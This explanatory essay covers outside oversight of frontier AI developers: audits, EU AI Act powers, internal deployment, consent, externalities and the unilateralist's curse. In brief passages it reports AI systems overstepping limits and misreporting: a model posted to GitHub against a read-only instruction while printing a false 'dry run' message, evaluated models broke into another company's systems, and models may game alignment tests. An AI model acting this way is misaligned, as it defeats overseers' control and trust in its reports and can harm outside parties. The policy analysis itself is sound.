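# Whether AI developers should answer to outside oversight, and who could provide it

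## What outside oversight of an AI developer means

Outside oversight of an AI developer is any arrangement in which people the developer does not control can examine, question or overrule its decisions. A developer is a company or other body that trains an AI model and decides when and how people use it. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they repeatedly have to decide whether to train a model further, use it inside the company, or release it. Each model may do a great deal of good or a great deal of harm, sometimes through the same ability.

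Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, decided in early 2026 who could use its model Claude Mythos Preview. Early in training, staff saw signs of unusually strong abilities. They restricted the model to a small group for 24 hours of tests, found no evidence that it pursued hidden goals of its own, and opened it to wide internal use on 24 February. Later tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. People can use that ability to repair software or to break into it. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave the model to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested the model. Anthropic took their results into account but made the decisions itself,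 and its written safety policy did not require it to hold the model back.

### The basic terms

Mythos Preview is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Definitions of the frontier differ. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. A company can estimate the number of operations before training starts and so know in advance whether the law will apply, but that number is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. The one-year standard follows ability more closely, but its boundary shifts whenever someone builds a better model.

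A safeguard is a measure that reduces the chance or severity of harm from a model. For example, Anthropic runs automatic filters alongside Mythos Preview to catch requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. In a minor failure of alignment, an early version of Mythos Preview tried to post a comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, despite an instruction to take read-only actions. The command it used also printed a false message calling the attempt a dry run.

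A safety framework is a developer's published rules for how it will test its models and what it will do at given levels of risk. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and one threshold in it concerns a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, abilities and safeguards. The card for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long.

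Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Anthropic's employees had been using versions of Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company published the system card on 7 April.

### Who oversees, when, and with what power

People discussing oversight often conflate three questions: who oversees the developer, at what point in a model's life, and with what power. Someone who calls for government regulation, for example, may mean an office that receives quarterly reports or an agency that can halt a training run, and these differ in both timing and power.

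In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine industry settings, including civil aviation, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They sorted auditors into four groups: public bodies, auditors appointed by a public body, auditors selected by the company, and the company's own staff. A single audit can involve several of these groups, because writing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it are separate tasks. They report that in nuclear cybersecurity, all four groups contribute to the methods, public bodies and the plants' own staff collect the evidence, and public bodies judge it.

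An examiner can work for another organisation and still depend on the developer. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists the decisions over which a developer must give up some control for outside scrutiny to be independent: who selects and pays the examiners, what they may investigate and how, what access they get, and what happens to their findings. Access matters especially because whoever grants it can in practice block any examination by refusing it.

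As for timing, there are five points at which an overseer can act:

- Before training, outsiders can advise on whether to train the model at all and how well the company must guard it, using forecasts from smaller models.
- During training, they can test unfinished versions and check whether the model's abilities have outgrown the company's safety measures.
- Before internal deployment, they can ask which employees and which other AI systems will have access to the model, and what it will be able to change on the company's computers.
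- At release, they can play the part of a malicious user and try to defeat the safeguards.
- After release, they can follow what users discover. Anderljung and colleagues point out that many abilities of earlier models came to light only then, when users found better ways to prompt the models or connected them to other software.

### The ladder of powers

The powers an overseer might hold, from weakest to strongest, are to see information, test the model, publish findings, demand changes, delay a decision, block it, and reverse a release.

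The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers ranging from information requests to market restrictions. *Article 91* lets the Commission ask a developer for documents and information. Under *Article 92*, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to examine it. *Article 93* lets it request measures to reduce a risk, or request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, together with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

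Using a lower power often produces the grounds for using a higher one. A request under Article 93 to mitigate a risk to the whole Union must follow an evaluation under Article 92 that has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The EU's enforcement began with the lowest power, the request for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Less than three weeks later, a Commission spokesperson publicly raised the possibility of recalls "in extreme cases", as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

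The middle of the ladder is easy to overlook. Publishing is a power in its own right, because a tester who finds a serious fault may have signed a contract that forbids telling anyone. A published finding compels nothing, but customers, investors and legislators can act on it. The power to delay differs from the power to block in what the overseer has to show. An official who blocks a model needs a reason to think it too dangerous, whereas a fixed period for testing applies before anyone knows the answer. Anderljung and colleagues, for instance, recommended at least six months of outside examination before the release of a frontier model. (Deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up is a broader idea, known as pacing.)

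Reversal has a practical limit. A developer can switch off access to a model it runs on its own computers. But if someone has stolen or leaked the model, or the developer has let the public download it, copies may remain in use whatever an official orders.

Someone can support one oversight power without supporting a stronger one. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, backed laws at the weakest level of oversight, which made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results, arguing that it was still unclear what form the risks would take. About a year later, by June 2026, he was calling for mandatory outside testing and for the strongest power, which lets a government block or reverse releases, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

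Three arrangements that come up repeatedly in the debate sit at different heights:

| Arrangement | Who examines the developer | When it usually acts | Powers it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published system card | Any reader, using what the developer chose to disclose | At release | To see some information |
| Outside audit | An outside body with access to non-public information | At intervals, or after a major change; it can cover internal deployment | To see, to test and, where the terms allow, to publish |
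| Regulator that can block | A public authority | Mostly at or after release | To see, test and demand changes; to block and, in the EU, to recall |

These categories overlap in practice. A system card may include the results of outside tests, as the one for Mythos Preview does, and a law may give an auditor's verdict consequences it would not have alone. Brundage and colleagues argue for audits because much of the information that matters for safety is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret, which limits what outsiders can learn from published documents.

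### Why most rules act at release

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the timing of current AI rules to the regulation of ordinary products, where legal duties begin when a product enters the market because the danger comes mainly from customers using it. Release also makes a model visible to outsiders. Users complain about it, researchers test it, the press covers it and competitors watch it. None of this happens with a model that only employees use, and officials cannot ask to inspect a model they do not know exists.

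California's SB 53 follows this pattern in part. A developer must publish a report on a model when it deploys the model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party. A system card can serve as the report. But the statute also covers internal use. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from such use, and must send the state a nonpublic summary of its assessments of that risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself.

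But some risks arise before release. A thief can steal a model as soon as it exists. Employees often work with versions that have fewer safeguards than customers' versions, including "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with any request. Kwon and Casper add that an internal model may be allowed to do things no customer's copy could, such as change the company's experimental code or start new training runs.

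Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. The 24 hours of tests had missed the most worrying behaviour, partly because it appeared in long working sessions that the tests could not imitate well. Anthropic concedes that it did not know how much risk those versions posed when it first used them, but judges that the risk proved manageable. Because this is the developer's own account, it is better evidence that trouble can start before release than of how much trouble there was.

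OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was evaluating had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which runs a large online library of AI models and data (Fatimah, 2026). At least one of the models that broke in was unreleased (Fortune, 2026). Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026).

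Internal use can also shape later models. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them, especially for AI research. If so, a rule that takes effect only at release will apply to a model some time after its most consequential use has begun.

Regulators in some other fields step in earlier. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing a new medicine on people. This is harder to copy for AI because a model's use may not have a clear starting point, as a clinical trial does. The model may pass gradually from an experiment to a tool that half the company relies on, with new data and permissions added along the way. Kwon and Casper warn that a rule strict enough to catch every step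 could burden legitimate research. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they review the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but does not define that word.

### The views and what divides them

People hold four broad views about who should have these powers. Some think the developer should keep making the decisions itself. Some want private overseers, such as auditors, evaluators and insurers, to do the checking. Others want governments to have the final say, including the power to stop a model, and others want the public to take part directly instead of leaving the matter to companies and officials. Many people combine these views and would give each power to a different overseer.

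Much of the disagreement is about four questions. Do developers keep their safety promises when no one can force them to? Can anyone rely on an auditor the developer chose? Would a government that could stop a model use that power for safety, or for other purposes? Should a developer delay a release to add safeguards it cannot yet show are useful, when the delay has drawbacks and a competitor may not wait?

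## The case that society must be able to check the developer

In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from an alignment failure as "low rather than very low". Recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain how its models behave. Anthropic assessed the risk, judged it acceptable and released the model for general use.

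People who want outside oversight object to this arrangement on five grounds. The public never agreed to bear the risk. The developer would not pay for most of the damage. It profits if the model is judged safe. Several developers who decide separately will release too much, even if all of them are careful. Nobody granted a private company so much power over other people's lives. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, and the arguments justify different oversight powers.

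### Risk without consent

The argument from consent has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is wrong to put people at risk of serious harm unless they agree, or someone entitled to decide for them agrees.
2. A developer that releases a frontier model puts such a risk on people who have not agreed, including people who will never use it.
3. So the developer may not make the decision alone.

Philosophers have argued about the first premise for decades. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg discuss a related problem about voting in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine three agents who could each carry out a project. Two favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect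 think it harmful. They write that it might seem morally better to count everyone's vote, not only those of the three agents, but they leave the question open.

They add that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because people who thought the project was a bad idea never acquired the means to carry it out. Something similar probably happens in AI, since someone who thinks nobody should build frontier models is unlikely to run a company that builds them.

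The first premise is too strong as it stands, because ordinary life is full of risks nobody agreed to. A driver puts every pedestrian on the route in slight danger without asking them. If each person had to consent to each risk, a single refusal could stop all traffic. A developer can't promise safety either, since nobody can reduce risks to precisely zero, as Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Defenders of the premise therefore have to say which risks need agreement.

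The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this test because most pedestrians also travel by car or bus, drivers need licences and usually insurance, and voters can elect people who will change the speed limit. A frontier model may also work to people's advantage, for instance by leading to new medicines, but the system is harder to call fair when the company that gains most also sets the terms on which everyone else bears the risk.

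The kind of harm matters as well as its probability. Suppose an activity gives each of eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a given year. If the deaths are independent, about 8,000 people die each year. Governments can count them, compensate the families and tighten the rules. Now suppose instead that the activity has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a single event that kills everyone. Each person's risk is the same, but in most years nothing happens and nobody learns anything, and after the event nobody is left to compensate. People tolerate everyday risks partly because they can correct mistakes, so that tolerance does not carry over to the second kind of risk.

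Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Amodei offers this as a reason to build carefully, but it also supports the argument from consent. If safeguards determine the risk, the people who bear it can accept or refuse specific conditions under which a developer may proceed.

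The remaining claim is about collective consent. A legislature could consent in advance to a whole class of models, as legislatures do for cars, without polling anyone about a particular release. But consent requires the ability to refuse, so some public body must be able to refuse.

### Harm the developer does not pay for

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. A company that considers only its own finances will release a model when the expected profit exceeds the damages it expects to pay. If most of the damage would fall on other people, or the total would exceed the company's assets, the company will sometimes release a model that does more harm than good.

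Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In an invented example on that scale, a release would earn a developer $2 billion but has a 1% chance of causing a $300 billion disaster. The developer's total worth is $100 billion, so no one could recover more than that from it. The expected harm is $3 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $1 billion. The developer therefore gains $1 billion on average, even though it and the victims together lose $1 billion.

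But these figures leave out the benefit to users. A developer captures only part of the good its model does, just as it bears only part of the harm. If users gain $4 billion beyond what they pay, the same release is worth $3 billion to society as a whole. A company might also hold back a model that the public would be better off having. So the fact that developers don't pay for all the harm they cause does not by itself show that they release too much.

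It does show that they will tend to spend too little on safeguards. Suppose that the developer could halve the chance of disaster by spending $0.8 billion. That would reduce the expected harm by $1.5 billion, so it is worth doing. It would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $0.5 billion, so a developer that cares only about its own accounts will not do it. This holds however much users gain from the model, provided that the safeguard does not make it less useful to them. (A safeguard that takes time has a further cost, the benefits lost while everyone waits.)

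One remedy is to hold developers liable for the harm their products cause. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable. In the example, liability deters the company only up to $100 billion, because beyond that the company is bankrupt and the threat of a larger claim changes nothing. Liability also requires officials or courts that can recognise the harm and trace it. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of lead in petrol. Governments in the 1920s had no efficient way to detect and regulate pollution, so if someone designed a harmful product, nobody was there to catch the mistake.

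Amodei relies more on reputation. Responsible practices attract staff and customers, and rivals then copy those practices, in what Amodei calls a "race to the top". Anthropic's new recruits are asked to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference, and Amodei reports that those companies almost always become more interested in it. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks this concern comes second to commercial ambition. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and it did not postpone the sale.

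Both probably describe something real. Reputation can reward a practice that recruits and customers can see. But few of them could tell whether a company had reduced the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, so reputation works better as an incentive when outsiders can inspect the safeguards and publish what they find. Inspection still doesn't change who bears the losses from a disaster. To correct the incentive directly, someone has to make the developer pay for those losses or require the safeguard.

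### The developer as judge in its own case

A developer profits when its model is judged safe to release. It also runs most of the tests and decides what to tell the public about them. This makes it a poor sole judge of the model's safety, so someone without a stake in the answer should be able to examine the evidence too.

Anderljung and colleagues make this argument and describe two ways the interest can do damage. A company may hide what it knows, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years, or it may avoid finding out, which requires no lie. Faults in a frontier model are easy to miss because the range of possible behaviour is vast and nobody understands the inner workings well, so a company that does not look hard may never find any. A company can also pass a fixed test without being safe. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions standards only while regulators were testing them.

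Amodei has conceded much of the point about evidence. Ball (2026) quotes him in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* as saying that, even with system cards as long as Anthropic's, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of what the company leaves out would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. But outside readers cannot tell whether an omission protects the public or the company.

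Anthropic has responded by letting selected outsiders see more. In October 2026 it began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access like an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, which in effect accepts that a financial stake can distort judgements about risk. The same concern applies to any of its own staff who hold equity, because staff regularly make such judgements about its models.

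An outside check need not insult honest developers, though their defenders may object that it does. Judges step aside from a relative's trial because even an honest person finds it hard to weigh evidence fairly with so much at stake. Anthropic did raise its own risk rating in September and publish the change, which a company intent on looking safe would have avoided. But no agreed test determines where "very low" ends and "low" begins, or how low the risk must be, and the company decided both itself.

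A harder objection is that outsiders may have nothing solid to check. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about safety that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test because training taught it to game the test. An outside evaluator may therefore be adding one more expert opinion to the company's. That limits how much anyone should trust a certificate of safety, but it does not justify leaving the matter to the developer, because an interest in the outcome has much more influence when the answer depends on judgement than when measurements settle it.

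Outside evaluators may have a conflict of interest too. Karpf asks who will pay the evaluators stationed inside Anthropic, and how well. If they earn a fifth as much as the employees around them, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs there eventually. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron, which failed to expose Enron's fraud.

This argument is about who sees the evidence, and giving access to independent people who are free to publish largely meets it. Anderljung and colleagues call reliable information almost necessary for good governance but far from sufficient. Karpf would go further, arguing that monitoring by invitation does not work when so much money is involved. Banks accept on-site supervisors, he says, because the law requires it and is backed by heavy fines.

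### Five careful developers

Unlike the arguments about money, the unilateralist's curse would still apply if developers cared only about the common good. Bostrom and colleagues gave this name to a problem that arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. The step happens if the most optimistic of them favours it, and that person is likely to have overestimated its value. The model comes from auction theory, where the winning bidder tends to overpay because the highest bid usually comes from whoever most overestimated the item's value.

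One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few could do little harm, but the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In an AI version of the model, five developers can each release a system with some new ability. The release would do more harm than good, with a net value of −1 counting everyone affected, but none of the developers knows this. Each developer's estimate equals the true value plus an independent random error. The errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between −2 and 0. Each developer releases if its own estimate is above zero.

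A single developer goes wrong only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. It correctly holds back the other 84% of the time. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.42. So there is a 58% chance that at least one of them releases. In general, if each of *N* developers has a chance *p* of wrongly releasing, the chance that at least one does is

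1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With ten developers it is 82%. None of these developers is greedy, and their estimates are right on average.

A careful developer could allow for this by reasoning that its choice matters only if everyone else has held back, and that their restraint is evidence against releasing. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies this reasoning to people deciding whether to write a paper that may do harm, and concludes that a rational person would stay silent even if their own information favoured writing it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each agent should be when the true value is uncertain and drawn from a bell curve around zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. If four developers followed that rule, the chance that at least one would make a release whose true value is −1 would fall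 from about 50% to 9%.

The calculation assumes that everyone knows how many others are deciding and trusts them to follow the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage it. Competing companies also have a reason to do the opposite, because a developer that expects a rival to release next month is likely to see the fact that the rival hasn't released yet as a chance to be first rather than a warning.

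Another weakness of the model is that real errors are not independent. Developers read the same research, use similar tests and hire from the same small group of people. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance of a bad release would drop back to 16%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, it is about 41%. Correlation therefore weakens the curse, but it also makes agreement among developers weaker evidence that they are right. If they all share a mistaken assumption, asking a sixth company will not reveal it. Someone who works from different evidence might, which is a reason to look for a check outside the industry.

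The form of the check matters a great deal. Bostrom and colleagues note that a group in which anyone can stop a project has the same problem in reverse, and they cite the permanent members' vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. If the release is worth +1 and five overseers, whose errors are like the developers', can each block it, there is a 58% chance that at least one will. The table uses the same assumptions to compare several arrangements. In the last two, the overseers' errors are independent of the developers' and of one another's.

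| Who decides | Chance that a release worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a release worth +1 does not |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five developers | 58% | 0.01% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 3% |
| Any one of five developers, unless a single overseer objects | 9% | 16% |
| Any one of five developers, unless one of five overseers objects | Under 0.01% | 58% |

A single overseer stops most of the bad releases but also about one good release in six. Five separate vetoes stop nearly all of the bad releases and most of the good ones. A majority vote limits both kinds of mistake because the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates don't decide the outcome. The table gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight. If a bad release could be catastrophic and irreversible, while a blocked good release can go ahead next year, a veto is more valuable than it appears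 in the table.

The majority vote also shows that a remedy need not come from outside. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (combining genetic material from different organisms) until they could discuss the dangers together. They kept to the agreement until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines. AI developers could try something similar, though Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

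*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the whole idea of restraining people who act alone. It relies on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little extra unilateralism did them good.

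Armstrong gives a more useful answer by explaining when to worry. Most of the time, institutions already deal with the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for development, since the later stages exist largely to detect such dangers. The researcher can be optimistic because other people will check. Armstrong thought the curse was most serious where society has no such protection, and named three cases: small chances of enormous harm, areas with little regulation, and new technologies. In 2016 Armstrong expected future AI to involve all three.

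### Power that nobody granted

Even if a developer's models were safe, it would pay for any damage, and it had no rivals, its authority would still be in question. People should be able to challenge decisions that shape many of their lives. Developers make such decisions when they choose what their models will do and for whom. So people should have a way to challenge these decisions that the developer does not control.

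In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, the legal scholars Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue that society must be able to check AI developers. They observe that AI companies regularly promise to serve the public interest, but that nobody agrees on what it requires. People have different values, so they disagree about, for instance, what political persuasion a model should be allowed to attempt and what kinds of work it should do. Better safety tests will not settle these disagreements, but whoever trains the model still has to choose an answer.

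Developers also choose who can use their models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable's filters block some harmless requests in biology and cybersecurity along with the dangerous ones, and Anthropic decides which people and organisations may use Mythos directly. Anthropic may be choosing well, but it is still a private company deciding who gets the model's full abilities.

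The argument applies even to a careful, well-meaning developer if one accepts the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which Cohen and Suzor draw on. In Pettit's account, a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in their life at will, even if that never happens. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind. On this view, people need a way to contest decisions that ignore their interests, such as a court or an ombudsman, because good intentions do not make power legitimate.

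Someone who does not share Pettit's view can reach a similar conclusion for practical reasons. The people who run a company change, as do the pressures on them, and even well-meaning people miss things. Cohen and Suzor value public challenge partly because it exposes errors and brings in people the company never thought to consult. A careful developer would presumably want to know about its errors and about the people it had overlooked.

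The case for a formal right to challenge an AI developer's decision is stronger when the decision affects more people and is harder to escape. A fair objection is that the argument for outside checks would also apply to newspapers, carmakers and search engines, which shape many lives without being elected. That customers can leave and the law already applies is a good answer for most companies, and for many of an AI developer's decisions. It is a weaker answer when only a few companies offer anything comparable, and it doesn't help people who were never customers, such as a job applicant whose prospective employer uses the model to sort applications. Cohen and Suzor themselves say that not every decision should be open to the same public or to the same degree.

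The overseer also needs legitimacy. An auditor that the developer hires has no more of a public mandate than the developer does, and inviting people to take part doesn't by itself make a company's process legitimate. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude, but Cohen and Suzor point out that in exercises of this kind the company usually keeps control of which questions it asks and what it does with the answers. Amodei agrees that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", so the disagreement is over whether society can insist on having one.

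### Scrutiny or a power to block

The conflict of interest is a reason to let outsiders see the evidence, run their own tests and publish the results, but it does not by itself show that they should make the decision. Anderljung and colleagues argue that developers should not decide alone. They ask for outside examination and for policymakers who can act on it, but they do not propose giving the examiners a veto.

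If developers don't pay for the harm they cause, there is a case for letting an outside body demand safeguards or payment. That case extends to blocking a release when the possible damage exceeds what the developer could ever pay and no available safeguard reduces the risk enough. The argument from legitimacy requires that someone be able to overrule the developer, but a court or regulator that acts on complaints after release might be enough, at least where the harm is reversible.

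The arguments from consent and the unilateralist's curse most directly support giving an outside body the power to block a developer. Consent requires that a public body be able to refuse, although it can do so through general rules. To avoid the unilateralist's curse, one optimistic developer must not be able to decide for everybody. Publishing a warning may not stop that developer, since it is the one least likely to believe the warning. But the same reasoning counts against giving many bodies separate vetoes, because a single pessimistic one could then block everybody. It favours one body that pools evidence from several sources.

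*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) proposes a power of this kind for the United States. Sexton argues that the government already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and that a frontier model that fails a mandatory review should not be released either. Decisions to block a release would have time limits and be as reversible as possible. Sexton admits that a president could use such a power for reasons unrelated to safety.

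A power to block is also only as good as the overseer's judgement. In the worked example, the overseer estimates a release's value as accurately as the developers do. If it knows much less, so that its errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, it will stop a release worth +1 about 37% of the time, and a release worth −1 will still go ahead 21% of the time.

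## The case for leaving the decision with the developer

People who would leave the decision with the developer expect most overseers to judge models much less accurately than the company does. They usually accept that a developer should publish its safety rules and test results, and that courts can make it pay for harm. But they want the company to keep the final say over whether to train, use or release a model. Few people make every argument for this position. Amodei and Dean Ball, a former White House AI policy official, have made some of the best arguments for parts of it, but both now want outside checks as well.

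### What the builders know

The people who trained a model know what data went into it, which tests it nearly failed and where its safeguards are weak. A regulator would have to get all this from them, and by the time officials had turned it into a rule, the company would probably be training a different model. Amodei calls this the Hayekian point. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among the people in it, so no central planner can collect it. Regulators who lack the developer's knowledge tend to write burdensome rules that don't work.

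A related problem is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, society can easily change its course but does not yet know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A legislator in 1905 could easily have restricted the motor car, but could not have foreseen smog or the spread of suburbs.

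Until 2026, Anthropic supported only disclosure laws, and it gave reasons of this kind. In 2023 and 2024 it thought that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon, or act against people on its own, but it did not know how best to test for these risks or reduce them. It feared that an early law would impose pointless requirements and miss the main dangers. It had already met this problem with its own safety policy. According to Amodei, when the company writes a fixed list of requirements for future models, 95% of its compliance work can go to requirements that turn out to matter very little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. A law is much harder to revise than a company's policy. Anthropic hoped that legislators could use the evidence from disclosure to write better rules later.

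California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI, shows how quickly a rule can go out of date. Like the later SB 53, it set a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month that OpenAI released o1 and the smaller o1-mini. OpenAI had made these models more capable by training them to reason at length before answering, a method that did not depend on a larger training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

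Amodei changed his mind because Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability showed that at least one of the predicted dangers was real, and he thought others might soon follow. By June 2026 he believed the risks were clear enough for a law to target four of them: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He still applies the old argument to the next stage. If models come to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than airliners, he thinks they may need harsher rules, but he does not want anyone to write those rules yet.

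This history also shows the limits of developers' knowledge, since Anthropic's own list missed some of the biggest risks. Its advantage over a legislature was therefore that it could correct the list faster, which supports having rules that an agency can update quickly but only weakly supports having none. Hayek's point applies to developers too, because a company that knows how it trained a model may know little about how hospitals, banks or criminals will use it. Technical knowledge also doesn't determine how much risk it is acceptable to impose on strangers.

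Ball makes a narrower argument about knowledge in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, published in June 2026, shortly before he was due to join OpenAI. He knew nobody in the Trump administration with experience of frontier AI, and thought that a safety standard written that month might be irrelevant by September. He also thinks people can learn what good safeguards look like only by watching many people use a released model. He concludes that the developers' own safety frameworks are the best available starting point for a standard, but he would have outside auditors, perhaps licensed by the government, check that each company follows its framework.

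The claim that developers know best would be much weaker if outside testers with good access often found serious faults that a company's own staff had missed, and stronger if they mostly confirmed what the company already knew.

### Regulating uses, or the whole company

Some people would leave model developers largely alone because they think others are better placed to prevent harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, because organisations must rearrange their work around it and will test it on small tasks before trusting it with important ones. Most high-risk industries already have rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want regulators to concentrate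 on how people use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a criminal who uses AI for phishing, which means tricking people by email into giving up passwords or money. The criminal collects details from social media profiles, asks a model for a persuasive message, and then breaks into the accounts of people who fall for it. Nothing in the request shows the model whether it came from a criminal or a marketing department. If the developer blocks such requests, honest customers lose a useful service, and if it allows them, criminals benefit. Email filters and browser warnings work regardless of who wrote the message. Against biological weapons, they would likewise use a defense outside the model, by screening people who order dangerous materials.

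They call this approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which is any attempt to limit who can have powerful AI, including requiring a licence to build or release a model. Nonproliferation can fail all at once if someone leaks a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one. It also leaves everyone dependent on a few models, so a single flaw affects them all, much as the wide use of Microsoft Windows helped computer worms spread in the 2000s.

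Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the argument from consent. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they consider the belief that AI may cause a catastrophe to be one of these. Estimates of the probability often differ by orders of magnitude, because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to base them on. A supporter of the argument from consent could reply that the people exposed to the risk have freedoms too, and that uncertainty about its size is no reason to let the company decide for them.

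The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan's account of AI's slow economic effects but not with their view of its risks. He thought extraordinary rules, including bans on selling some products, were justified because even developers do not know what dangerous abilities their next model will have. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on predicted harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking, and they want a stronger justification for each. They note that the American government once restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later government decisions removed the restrictions, and online banking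 now depends on encryption.

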